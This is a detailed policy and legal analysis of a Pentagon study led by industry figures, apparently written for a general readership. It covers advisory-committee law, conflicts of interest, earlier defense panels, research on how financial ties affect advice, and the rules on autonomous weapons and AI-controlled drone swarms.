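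*Food Chemical News v. Young* (1990) is a better precedent for the Pentagon. The FDA had hired a federation of scientific societies to examine food safety questions, and the federation set up an expert panel to help. A trade publication sued for access to the panel's meetings. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the act didn't apply, because the federation had created the panel and picked its members, and the panel reported to the federation. The FDA's payment for the work wasn't enough to make the panel a government committee.

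MITRE would be in the federation's position, as the contractor that produces the final report. But the FDA hired an organization that then assembled its own experts, while Hegseth named Musk, Luckey and Gingrich himself on 30 September. The panel had met twice by the time MITRE announced its part on 2 October. MITRE may have signed a contract earlier, so the announcement date doesn't establish when the contract began. A contract dated after the first meeting would seriously weaken the Pentagon's case.

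Another D.C. Circuit decision, *Byrd v. EPA* (1999), is probably a bigger problem for the plaintiffs. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted outside scientists to review its work on benzene and suggested names to a contractor, which made the final choice. The court held that the EPA had neither established nor utilized the panel, even though it had wanted the review and influenced who served on the panel. So Michael could have sent MITRE a list of candidates without turning the group into a federal committee. Hegseth went further by announcing the leaders in a speech, but if MITRE freely chose the other 18 members, its lawyers could make a respectable argument based on *Byrd*.

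The plaintiffs can reply that MITRE isn't an ordinary private contractor. In the 1989 case, the Supreme Court said that "utilized" could include groups that "quasi-public" organizations form for an agency, and gave the National Academy of Sciences as an example. The D.C. Circuit applied the act to one of the academy's committees in 1997. Congress responded by exempting that academy and the National Academy of Public Administration, but not federally funded research centers like the one managing this study. Courts haven't settled whether such a center is quasi-public, but MITRE's long dependence on government sponsors helps the plaintiffs.

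In a more recent case, the D.C. Circuit revived a dismissed lawsuit over an informal advisory group, according to Justia's *VoteVets Action Fund v. United States Department of Veterans Affairs* (2021). A veterans' group alleged that an unofficial "Mar-a-Lago Council" had advised the department for nearly two years without following the act. The court found only that the allegations were plausible, so the plaintiffs in the present case will still need to prove theirs.

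On the public facts, the panel looks more like a committee that Hegseth established than one that MITRE did, given the memo, his choice of leaders and Michael's responsibility for the work. That judgment could change if the contract gives MITRE real power to choose members, set the questions and overrule the co-directors. Providing administrative support would not be enough.

If the Pentagon wins this argument and the co-directors aren't employees, section 208 and the duty to meet in public won't apply to them. That would leave MITRE's own unpublished safeguards, any agreements the members signed, and the purchasing rules for contractors.

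### Whether SpaceX or Anduril could lose the right to bid

Purchasing rules on organizational conflicts of interest apply to companies and can affect a later competition even when nobody has committed a crime. Lawyers usually divide these conflicts into three types.

**Biased ground rules** arise when a company helps write the requirement for something it then wants to sell, as SpaceX might with sensors near the Moon.

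**Unequal access to information** arises when a company learns something useful through its government work that other bidders can't see, such as a competitor's test results or the amount the Pentagon expects to pay.

**Impaired objectivity** arises when a company judges its own products or those of a competitor. If Anduril were paid to compare its interceptor with a rival's, nobody could be confident in the result, however careful its engineers were.

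In 2025 the Trump administration began rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, to make it shorter, but contracting officers, who sign contracts for the government, still have to look for significant conflicts of this kind and avoid, neutralize or reduce them. Congress had reinforced that duty in a 2022 law that required regulators to update the rules and provide better examples. Dealing with a conflict can mean excluding a company from a competition, though officials often accept a firewall that keeps the people with inside knowledge away from the bid.

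The older text set more detailed ground rules. It generally barred a company from supplying a system if the company had prepared the work statement, or had provided material that led to one "directly, predictably, and without delay". One exception applied when more than one contractor had helped. The newer, shorter text leaves more to the contracting officer's judgment, but the older wording is still a useful guide to how officials and judges think about the problem.

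By that standard, a general report in January is unlikely to disqualify SpaceX or Anduril from any contract. Officials would have to turn "better surveillance near the Moon" into a requirement, and they would make many choices of their own in doing so. A company would be more likely to be disqualified if its founder proposed a specific number of satellites, a launch limit and a data link, and the Pentagon copied all three into a request for bids. SpaceX could also argue that no single company wrote the recommendation, since the panel has 21 members.

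These rules mainly cover contractors, and neither SpaceX nor Anduril is known to have a contract for the study. If Musk or Luckey works for MITRE as a consultant, his agreement might impose similar restrictions, and a contracting officer might treat his knowledge as his company's. Different rules apply if he is a special government employee. The purchasing regulation has long barred officials from awarding contracts to companies that government employees control. For special government employees, the ban applied only in certain cases, such as when the contract arose directly from their government work or was one they could influence. Musk controls SpaceX's votes, so this exception could matter a great deal to him.

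A losing bidder could raise any of this in a bid protest, a formal challenge to a contract. The bidder would need what protest decisions call "hard facts", not just suspicion. That is another reason for MITRE to keep a list of who attended each briefing.

The Pentagon can waive the conflict rules in writing if it decides that applying them would harm the government's interests. It can also use an "other transaction", a flexible agreement that falls outside the purchasing regulation and that it often chooses for prototypes. Under such an agreement, a company could build a prototype of a recommended system without the usual conflict review, unless officials wrote similar protections into the agreement.

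### The documents that would settle the question

A few pages of paperwork would answer most of these questions, and much of it could be released without revealing anything about future weapons.

| Possible status | Duties it brings | Document that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Special government employee | Stay out of particular matters that affect his own finances unless he has a waiver; file a financial disclosure; make no private use of inside information | Appointment letter or personnel form, with any waiver or recusal |
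| Outside representative on a federal advisory committee | Section 208 doesn't apply to him; the Pentagon must provide a charter, balance, notice, open meetings and records | Committee charter and his appointment letter |
| Member of a group that MITRE created and controls | Follow MITRE's safeguards and any agreement he signed; the advisory committee act doesn't apply | The Pentagon's contract with MITRE, and MITRE's agreements with members |
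| Consultant or subcontractor whose company may bid later | Follow the conflict terms in his contract; his company may need a firewall or have to stay out of a competition | Consulting agreement or subcontract, with any plan for managing conflicts |

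## What earlier industry-led defense panels show

For decades, outsiders have advised the Pentagon on how to prepare for the next war. Their record bears on both main objections to the study, since some advisers stood to profit and some reports had no effect. It also includes business leaders who did the job well.

### Gingrich and the Hart-Rudman Commission

In 1998, when Gingrich was Speaker of the House, he and President Bill Clinton agreed that the country needed a broad study of its security in the 21st century. Defense Secretary William Cohen chartered a commission led by two former senators, Democrat Gary Hart and Republican Warren Rudman. Gingrich helped start the commission and was one of its 14 members, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Alarms Unheeded*.

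The commissioners had to analyze the threats, propose a strategy and judge whether the government could carry it out. They took two and a half years, spent $10 million of the Pentagon's money and visited two dozen countries. Hegseth has given the co-directors 120 days and told them to leave strategy alone.

Business interests don't seem to have caused much trouble on the Hart-Rudman Commission. *Hart-Rudman Calls for Homeland Defense* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2001) lists one member who had run Lockheed Martin, Norman Augustine, alongside former politicians, officials, military officers and journalists. Most of the commission's 50 recommendations concerned how to organize the government, so they offered a weapons company little new business.

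The commission's main proposal, in January 2001, was a new agency for homeland security. Hart and Rudman presented it to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, Secretary of State Colin Powell and National Security Advisor Condoleezza Rice, but got no commitments. Rudman later said the report "went into a dustbin at the White House". After the attacks of 11 September, the government created a Department of Homeland Security, which began work in 2003. The commission had also wanted a single homeland security committee in each house of Congress. Congress never made that change, and a decade later more than 100 committees and subcommittees claimed a say over the department.

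This is good evidence that a report changes little by itself. The commissioners were right about the danger, but their main idea was adopted only after an attack. However, Clinton and Gingrich had both left office by the time the final report came out, so nobody powerful felt responsible for it. If Hegseth keeps his job, he will receive the findings he asked for with two years of Trump's term left.

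The effect of the delay is harder to judge. Rudman thought that adopting every recommendation at once "probably wouldn't have made a difference" to the attacks. The Annenberg center was also using the commission's story to argue for fewer oversight committees, so it had a reason to stress the harm of ignoring good advice. At the time, some people expected the commission to fail. SourceWatch's *U.S. Commission on National Security/21st Century* lists a May 2000 Weekly Standard article that called it Gingrich's "last boondoggle".

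### Richard Perle and the Defense Policy Board

Gingrich also sat on the Defense Policy Board during its best-known scandal. The board discusses long-term questions, including what kinds of weapons to develop. In early 2003 it had 30 members and met four times a year, for two days each time. It didn't vote or write reports, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2003), so there is no list of recommendations to check against later decisions.

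The center, an investigative news organization, found that at least nine members had ties to companies that had won more than $76 billion in defense contracts in two years. These ties varied widely. One member was a senior vice president at the construction company Bechtel, which was bidding for work in Iraq, while former defense secretary James Schlesinger chaired MITRE's board of trustees. The center acknowledged that nothing indicated that a seat on the board gave a company a decisive advantage.

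The board's chairman, Richard Perle, was advising Global Crossing, a bankrupt telecommunications company that needed a government committee's approval for a sale to foreign buyers. Rumsfeld, whom Perle advised, sat on that committee. The New York Times reported that Global Crossing would pay Perle $725,000, most of it only if the sale went through. Representative John Conyers, the top Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate and put his letter in the Congressional Record (Conyers 2003). Within days, Perle resigned as chairman but kept his seat on the board. He said he would take nothing from the sale and would give any fee for past work to the families of American troops killed or hurt in Iraq, according to Fox News' *Key Rumsfeld Adviser Perle Resigns*.

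The investigators confirmed most of the outside work and cleared him anyway. In the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Alleged Conflict of Interest and Misuse of Public Office* (2003), they gave two main reasons:

- They interviewed Perle and six other members and read summaries of the meetings, and found no sign that the board had discussed a specific matter involving his clients.
- Some limits on representing clients before the government apply only to advisers who serve more than 60 days a year. Perle served eight.

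The investigators also looked at an affidavit, written for the bankruptcy court, that advertised Perle's "intimate knowledge" of national security. Perle had objected to the wording, then signed a second version after someone wrongly assured him that it had been removed. The investigators called this careless but of little consequence, since nobody had filed the affidavit with the court.

Perle's defenders can fairly say that the accusations failed, and his critics that the rules let an adviser to the defense secretary take money from a company that needed the secretary's approval. The investigators even concluded that a reasonable person who knew the facts would see no appearance of a conflict. That conclusion was generous, because Perle had just lost the chairmanship over that appearance.

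Musk and Luckey would find it harder to use his defense, because the inspector general relied on the board's discussions being general, and Hegseth has asked for something more specific. They may also work far more than eight days.

### Eric Schmidt's AI commission

The closest precedent for the current study is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 to work out what the country needed to do about AI. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, was vice chairman. Its 15 members included people from Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business (Defense One, 2021). Safra Catz, the member from Oracle, is now also on Hegseth's panel.

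#### What Schmidt owned

Schmidt kept investing in AI while he led the commission. Warren (2022) listed several of the investments in a letter to Lloyd Austin, then the defense secretary. Schmidt's venture capital firm had backed Duality Technologies, which won contracts from a Pentagon research agency during his chairmanship, and Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force had picked for work worth up to $950 million. He had also put his own money into Beacon, which uses AI to manage freight.

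The $950 million was a ceiling, and the Air Force gave dozens of other companies contracts with the same ceiling, so the figure is much less impressive than it looks. Senator Warren's better point was that the commission had urged the government to spend far more on AI, reaching $32 billion a year on research by 2026, while its chairman owned stakes in companies that could expect some of the money.

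Schmidt doesn't appear to have broken any rules. He had disclosed the Beacon investment to the government. CNBC, which made the investment public, reported no sign of anything unlawful, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Eric Schmidt Helped Write AI Laws Without Disclosing Investments*. Some commissioners recused themselves when their employers' interests came up. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, for example, said he had abstained from work on some of the recommendations.

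Schmidt was also largely right. AI has become at least as important as his commission predicted, and someone with no investments who gave the same advice in 2021 would look farsighted today. This is a reason not to treat a conflict of interest as proof of bad advice, though it doesn't excuse the conflict.

#### The lawsuit over its meetings

The commission met in private for its first year. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, counted dozens of meetings and more than 100 briefings in that time. EPIC sued in September 2019. The government argued that the commission couldn't be an advisory committee because a judge had already ruled that it was an agency under freedom-of-information law. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District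 of Columbia held that it was both an agency and an advisory committee. He ordered it to announce its meetings, open them to the public and publish its records.

EPIC won 248 days after filing suit. The watchdog groups sued over Hegseth's study 87 days before its deadline, so at EPIC's pace they would get a ruling in early July 2027, more than five months after that deadline. The AI commission still had nine months of work left when it lost, so the order changed how it finished. The commissioners approved their final report in March 2021 after a series of public meetings. Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021) reported that the two sides settled the rest of the case that July.

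The court had opened the meetings to the public, but the finances of the chairman, Schmidt, stayed private. He had filed a 38-page financial disclosure, much longer than those of the other commissioners, and the government withheld every page from people who asked for it, according to EPIC's *Playing Both Sides*. If CREW, Public Citizen and POGO win their case, they may still learn very little about what Musk owns, even if they learn a lot about what he said.

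#### How much became law

By its own count, the commission got more than 19 of its recommendations into the defense policy act for fiscal 2021 before its final report was out (ExecutiveGov (2021)). That is an impressive record for an advisory panel, and quite different from Hart-Rudman's. Congress had created this commission, and congressional leaders had chosen most of its members. The commissioners also reported several times before the final report, so lawmakers could use their ideas in whichever bill came next.

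The larger sums are harder to trace to the commission. Warren quotes Schmidt as saying the commission helped get one bill "modified by $200 billion". He may have been right, but people who lead commissions tend to overstate their influence, and many others were also lobbying for more technology spending at the time. Government spending on nonmilitary AI research stayed far below the $32 billion the commission wanted.

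This case weakens the claim that such panels change nothing. It also makes the conflict of interest more worrying, because Schmidt's financial interests would have mattered much less if Congress had ignored him.

### Business leaders who did the job well

In 1985 President Reagan asked David Packard, co-founder and chairman of the electronics company Hewlett-Packard, to lead a commission on how the Pentagon managed itself and bought weapons. Packard had been deputy defense secretary, and his company sold equipment to the military. The commission finished in about a year, and Congress quickly acted on two of its main recommendations, creating a vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a senior official in charge of buying weapons.

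Packard's case shows that a serving executive can lead a useful study quickly and get results. Like Hart and Rudman, though, he mostly recommended organizational changes, which made little difference to Hewlett-Packard's sales. The results were also limited. *The Impact of the Packard Commission's Recommendations on Reducing Cost Overruns on Defense Acquisition Contracts* (Christensen, Searle and Vickery, 1999) examined 269 completed defense contracts and found that the reforms Congress adopted hadn't reduced overruns.

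A smaller project went better. In 2016, when Schmidt chaired the Defense Innovation Board, some of its members visited the center in Qatar that ran the air war against the Islamic State and found airmen planning refueling flights on a whiteboard. The Pentagon's innovation unit had a small team write software for the job within months, for a few million dollars at most, and the Air Force credited it with saving hundreds of thousands of dollars a week in fuel. In 2017 the Air Force canceled the official program to modernize such centers, which had been running for years.

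An experienced software executive notices a whiteboard that everybody else has stopped seeing. This is a real benefit, and the kind Hegseth has in mind. The advisory board achieved it by looking at a present problem and asking why nobody had fixed it. The software's developers could then find out within weeks whether it worked, but nobody can check a forecast of war near the Moon that way.

The largest precedent is from the Second World War. William Knudsen resigned as president of General Motors in 1940 to help run American arms production, and did it so well that two years later the Army made him a lieutenant general directly from civilian life. General Motors won more war contracts than any other company, which is unsurprising because it was already the country's biggest manufacturer. Unlike Musk and Luckey, Knudsen gave up his company post first. Many other executives stayed on their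 companies' payrolls while they worked for the government, and a Senate committee under Harry Truman complained in 1942 that such men couldn't help favoring big business.

### Musk's four months in government

Musk's record as an adviser is short. President Trump created DOGE on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Its official purpose was to modernize the government's technology, but its staff cut jobs, grants and contracts across the government. Musk was its public face until he left at the end of May.

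Accounts of who led DOGE conflicted, as do accounts of who leads Hegseth's study. Trump said publicly that Musk ran DOGE, while a White House official told a court that Musk didn't work there and was only an adviser to the president, with no formal power to make decisions. The White House later named someone else as DOGE's acting administrator. The DOGE precedent gives some reason to suspect that the vagueness about who leads the study is useful.

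Musk was new to federal budgets, as he is to war, and his first forecast of how much he could cut was more than ten times too high. He initially suggested $2 trillion, then aimed for $1 trillion, and by April 2025 expected about $150 billion. Even that figure rested on weak accounting. Early on, DOGE's public list of savings valued a canceled immigration contract at $8 billion when it was worth at most $8 million.

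There is weaker evidence that Musk used the job to enrich himself. In April 2025, while he was still in government, the Space Force assigned SpaceX about $5.9 billion of future launches, more than it gave either of the two competing companies. The competition began long before Trump took office, and SpaceX had the best launch record of the three. It would probably have won just as much if Musk had not joined the government. His role made a deserved award look worse, which hurts both SpaceX and the public.

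#### The disputed Pentagon visit

On 20 March 2025, The New York Times reported that the Pentagon planned to brief Musk the next day on its secret plan for a possible war with China. Tesla has one of its largest factories in Shanghai, which gave the Chinese government ways to pressure him.

Trump and Hegseth denied the story. Hegseth said the meeting would be an informal discussion of innovation and efficiency, and Trump said China wouldn't come up. Musk met Hegseth at the Pentagon for more than an hour on 21 March. Musk called the report false and said he looked forward to seeing the leakers prosecuted. The Times stood by its reporting that officials had planned a China briefing. There is no public evidence that Musk saw the war plan, and both accounts could be partly true if the Pentagon changed the agenda after the story appeared.

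After the denial, Trump told reporters that he wouldn't want to show such a plan to outsiders, certainly not to a businessman with interests in China, and he named Musk as an example. Critics make the same argument about inside information, but Trump made it even though he benefits from Musk's support. A study of America's future weapons with a classified annex seems to raise the same concern.

### Technology executives in the Army Reserve

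In June 2025 the Army swore in four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, who had led research at OpenAI. They skipped most of the usual training and agreed to spend about 120 hours a year advising the Army on adopting new technology.

The Army said it would keep the four men off projects that could benefit their employers and stop them from passing information back. On paper, this arrangement is better than what is publicly known about Hegseth's study, because the men have a definite legal status and a rank, and the Army has at least described its safeguards against conflicts of interest.

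Still, the timing was awkward. Three days after the ceremony, the Pentagon announced an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million, and less than two months later the Army combined dozens of Palantir contracts into one with a ceiling of $10 billion. Officials must have been negotiating both deals for some time, so the commissions probably didn't lead to either. But outsiders couldn't tell from the contracts whether the barrier had worked. They would need to know which meetings Sankar and Weil attended.

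### Whether financial ties change advice

Individual cases can't show how often an adviser's financial interests affect his advice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has mostly studied whether agencies follow their own rules. *Federal Advisory Committees* (2004) found that some agencies had appointed members as representatives of outside groups even when they wanted the members' own impartial judgment, so the members never went through a conflict-of-interest review. *EPA Advisory Committees* (2019) found no ethics official's dated signature on 17 of the 74 financial disclosure forms the GAO checked at the Environmental Protection Agency. The missing signatures don't prove that the advice was bad, but they suggest that an agency's files are better evidence of its safeguards than its promises are.

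Medicine has better evidence on the advice itself, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts to vote on drugs and has long published many of the experts' ties to drug companies.

In the medical journal JAMA, Lurie and colleagues (2006) examined 221 of these meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one member had disclosed a conflict at 73 percent of them, and members almost never withdrew. The link between conflicts and votes was weak, and excluding every member with a conflict wouldn't have changed the overall result at any meeting. Several of the researchers worked for Public Citizen, which would presumably have welcomed evidence of a stronger link.

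Pham-Kanter (2014) looked at nearly 1,400 panel members who voted between 1997 and 2011, in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, and separated the kinds of tie. The differences were large:

| Member's ties | Odds of voting for the drug, compared with members who had no ties |
|---|---|
| To the drug's maker and also to its competitors | 1.16 times, which could easily be chance |
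| Only to the drug's maker | 1.49 times |
| A seat on an advisory board, only for the drug's maker | 4.97 times |

If a member with no ties had a 50 percent chance of voting yes, these odds would give a member with ties only to the maker about a 60 percent chance, and a member who advised only the maker about an 83 percent chance. Taking money from the whole industry seems to be much less of a problem than being tied to a single company.

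The average effect across studies is smaller. In a systematic review in the BMJ, Nejstgaard and colleagues (2020) combined studies of guidelines, advisory committee reports and opinion articles. They found that documents by people with financial conflicts of interest were about 26 percent more likely to be favorable. For the committee reports alone, the figure was 20 percent, and the data were barely consistent with no effect.

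None of these studies can fully determine whether financial ties change people's views or companies choose people who already agree with them. A company may hire a doctor who already likes its drug and would have voted for it anyway. Likewise, Luckey might support autonomous weapons even if he had no financial stake in them.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes a laboratory experiment on disclosure. People guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who could see it better. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid when the guess was too high suggested about $20, and those who also had to disclose this suggested about $24, perhaps because they felt that the warning made exaggeration fair. The guessers didn't discount the advice nearly enough. Students valuing coins are in a very different position from generals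 deciding budgets, but the experiment is a reason to doubt that publishing the co-directors' shareholdings would fix much by itself.

#### How far the medical findings transfer

The FDA screens its panels before they vote, and would never let the head of a drug company vote on that company's drug. Many of its committees have an industry representative, who can speak but has no vote. So the research covers people with fairly small ties, such as consulting fees, and offers little direct evidence about a founder who runs the company. A founder's ties presumably have a bigger effect.

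The subject matter probably makes the problem worse too. A drug panel has trial results, and a member who ignores them will look foolish. Hegseth's panel has to forecast wars that may never happen, so its members have much more room to believe what suits them. On the other hand, a vote on one drug can be worth billions to one company, while a sentence about the importance of autonomy helps hundreds of companies a little. The medical evidence is therefore most relevant to recommendations about particular systems and least relevant to broad ones.

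These studies would be hard to repeat on defense panels because the Defense Policy Board didn't vote and much of what such panels say is secret. A researcher could still compare the public recommendations of many panels with their members' holdings, if agencies released them.

### What a few cases can prove

People tend to remember panels that had a scandal or made a prophecy. Perle is in this account because he resigned, while board members who disclosed their shares and recused themselves when necessary rarely get written about. The cases above are therefore not a random sample, and they can't show what share of industry advisers have serious conflicts.

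A researcher could get a fairer sample by drawing 50 commissions at random from the catalog in the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions*, which covers those created by Congress since 1989. But the catalog includes only temporary bodies that Congress set up, so the sample would miss permanent Pentagon boards and panels like Hegseth's that a defense secretary creates by memo. Those may well have weaker safeguards, since no law specifies who sits on them.

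Even counting successes is tricky. The Future of Defense Task Force, a bipartisan group of House members, made 55 recommendations in 2020. The Office of Rep. Moulton's *Future of Defense Taskforce Implementation Report* (2023) found that the government had fully or nearly fully carried out 14 of them and had started or partly carried out another 34. The success rate is 25 percent if only the 14 count and 87 percent if the 34 count too. Seth Moulton had helped lead the task force, so he had an obvious reason to prefer the higher figure. The government might also have done many of the 14 things anyway. The AI commission's figure of more than 19 is even harder to interpret, because it doesn't come with the number that Congress turned down.

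A few cases can still disprove sweeping claims. Outside advice sometimes becomes law, as the AI commission's did, and a serving executive can lead a good study, as Packard did. Perle and Schmidt apparently complied with the ethics rules that applied to them, so Hegseth's defenders can't say that existing rules would catch every conflict worth worrying about.

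## What the study could mean for AI in weapons

Musk's and Luckey's companies both have a lot to gain from military AI. The study could affect their sales, as well as which jobs the Pentagon gives to software, how much testing that software gets, and how closely a person has to be involved when a weapon fires. Hegseth and President Trump had already taken positions on much of this before the co-directors started work.

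### The January AI strategy

Hegseth presented his AI strategy in January 2026 at SpaceX's Texas site, on the visit when Musk introduced him. In the memo behind it, which the Department of War (2026) dated 9 January, he ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force and set up seven projects. Each has a single leader and has to show progress every month. Four of them bear directly on fighting:

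- **Swarm Forge** pairs elite units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting with AI, and against it.
- **Agent Network** develops AI agents to help run battles, from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.
- **Ender's Foundry** builds AI-driven simulations.
- **Open Arsenal** is supposed to turn intelligence about an enemy's technology into weapons "in hours not years".

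Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely an AI system's behavior matches what people want from it. His rule is reasonable for a program that drafts supply orders, because a clerk can correct a bad order, but it is much harder to defend for software that helps choose targets. He didn't distinguish between the two.

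The study may have trouble helping with this strategy, because Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and nobody can say which model will be best in 2030. His officials could use advice on things that change more slowly, such as drone hardware, which the Pentagon will keep through many generations of software. If enemies will usually be able to jam radio links, a drone needs enough computing power on board to work alone. Otherwise, a cheaper drone can rely on a distant data center.

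Two former leaders of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center doubt that the Pentagon can carry out Hegseth's plans, though neither was objecting to AI in weapons. Hegseth also reorganized the Pentagon's technology offices under Michael that week. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded the center, said the changes looked good on paper but that he was "cynical about execution", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI*. His successor, Mike Groen, agreed and said he looked forward to the day "we stop writing org charts and start writing code".

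### What the Autonomous Warfare Command would need

The Autonomous Warfare Command is supposed to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star officer by 1 October 2027. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities". Special Operations Command already has such powers and uses them to buy some of its own equipment. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported that each service will also set up a component of the new command.

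According to the memo that Vincent obtained, part of the command's mission is "winning the cost exchange". If an enemy sends 100 drones that cost $30,000 each, the attack costs $3 million. A base that fires one $4 million missile at each drone spends $400 million, so it loses the exchange even if it stops them all. If it instead uses two $15,000 interceptors per drone, it spends $3 million and breaks even.

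A useful forecast for the command would include how those numbers are likely to change. If attacking drones become twice as fast, the cheap interceptor may miss and the base would have to fire missiles again. The command also needs to know which jobs require autonomy. A drone that carries water to a platoon may need to steer around trees but not recognize people, and buying it is a much easier decision than buying one that attacks.

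Hegseth wants the command to put engineers and entrepreneurs alongside frontline units so that they can change a drone as soon as an enemy finds a way to counter it. Ukraine has shown how valuable this is. But such rapid changes leave less time to test whether a software update has made the drone worse at distinguishing tanks from tractors.

### What the rules on autonomous weapons require

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The Federation of American Scientists noted at the time that the directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further human action. The department updated the directive in January 2023 but left its core unchanged, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

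The directive allows autonomous weapons and doesn't require a person to approve every shot, though many people assume otherwise. The 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the situation. A ship's captain might switch on a gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself, because no person could react in time and there is little else in the sky to hit. Giving the same freedom to a drone hunting gunmen in a crowded city would be reckless.

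Most new autonomous weapons have to pass two senior reviews:

1. Before formal development starts, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the plan. They look at whether the design allows for human judgment, whether the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended, how the developers will test it, and whether it looks lawful.
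2. Before troops get the weapon, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the research chief's place. This time the officials need evidence from realistic tests, a final legal review, and controls that a trained operator can readily understand.

Some weapons are exempt from these reviews, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets or specific target groups that a person has selected, are also exempt. The deputy defense secretary can waive most review requirements for an urgent military need.

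The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is likely to cause trouble. If a soldier sends a drone to destroy three tanks she has seen on a screen, she has selected the targets. If she tells it to destroy any armored vehicle it finds in a certain valley that afternoon, it is less clear that she has selected them. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update because people can't agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. A company selling a drone would prefer the reading that exempts it from the extra reviews.

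#### Michael's several jobs

If the co-directors recommend a new autonomous weapon, Michael will be one of the three officials who must approve it before development begins, because he is the under secretary for research and engineering.

Michael also oversees a "Barrier Removal Board" that Hegseth created in January to speed up AI projects. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where he wanted obstacles removed, and gave the board the power to waive requirements that aren't written into law. Hegseth called the board a "SWAT team", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Directive 3000.09 is policy rather than law, but the board may not be able to waive it, because a deputy secretary approved the directive and reserved the power to waive its reviews. Michael will still be under pressure to approve things quickly,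 and he will be judging ideas from a study he oversaw.

#### The update that Trump ordered

The 2023 rules may already be out of date. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and told him to review it every year. The update was due by 3 September, almost four weeks before Hegseth commissioned the study. Congress requires the Pentagon to notify it within 30 days of a change to the directive, but the public may not hear about it as quickly.

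Trump said little about what the new version should contain. He wanted "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. He defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". That is a sensible requirement, but on its own it is weaker than human judgment over the use of force, because an operator could meet it by stopping a drone after it has hit the wrong truck.

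The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the order could signal a major change. It could instead lead to a modest revision, as happened in 2023.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat who fought in Iraq as a Marine, worried about the deadline. In a letter that June, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would keep autonomous weapons from attacking American troops. He pointed out that allies might restrict use of their bases or airspace after an accident, which would give an enemy a reason to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded system.

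### The contest for voice-controlled swarms

The question of human control comes up in a $100 million prize contest that the Pentagon opened in January 2026 to find software that would let one person direct a swarm of drones by voice. The Defense Innovation Unit ran the contest with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, part of Special Operations Command. SpaceX entered with xAI, which it had just bought.

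The organizers planned about six months of work in stages. Entrants would start with software alone, then try it on real drones. Later stages would add "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally cover a mission from "launch to termination". A company could therefore start with something close to a voice-operated remote control and end up working on an attack.

OpenAI had a smaller role. Defense companies in the contest, including Applied Intuition, proposed using its technology, but it didn't submit its own entry. Bloomberg reported in February that OpenAI's models would only turn a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not fly the swarm, connect to its weapons or have authority over targets.

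That limit matters, but a model that translates orders can still cause a disaster. If an officer says "search east of the road and report back" and the model produces an order to search and attack, the rest of the system may carry out that order exactly. Showing the officer the order on a screen before the drones act on it would catch many such errors and add a delay of a few seconds.

The limit is also hard to enforce. OpenAI said its partners had included its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. OpenAI can set rules for how customers use such a model, but it can't see what they do with it or switch it off.

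### What Musk used to say about autonomous weapons

In July 2015 Musk signed an open letter from AI and robotics researchers that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The letter predicted that such weapons would become cheap and common, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and would suit assassins and dictators as well as armies. The proposed ban did not cover remotely piloted drones when people choose the targets.

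Musk went further in 2018, when he signed a pledge neither to take part in nor to support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The pledge is harder to reconcile with his recent work than the 2015 letter is, because it covered his own conduct and not just what governments should do.

Musk told an Air Force conference in early 2020 that the future belonged to drones with local autonomy, and added that he was describing what would happen, not what he wanted. That seems to be the closest he has come to explaining his change of position. The position is coherent, since someone can favor a ban, conclude that nobody will agree to one, and decide that his own country should have the weapons. But it doesn't explain why he would join the business himself after pledging to stay out of it.

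Entering the swarm contest doesn't prove that Musk broke his pledge. If a person chooses every target, neither document would cover SpaceX's software. The last stage of the contest makes that less certain, and the study would be a natural place for Musk to clear it up by saying what SpaceX would refuse to build.

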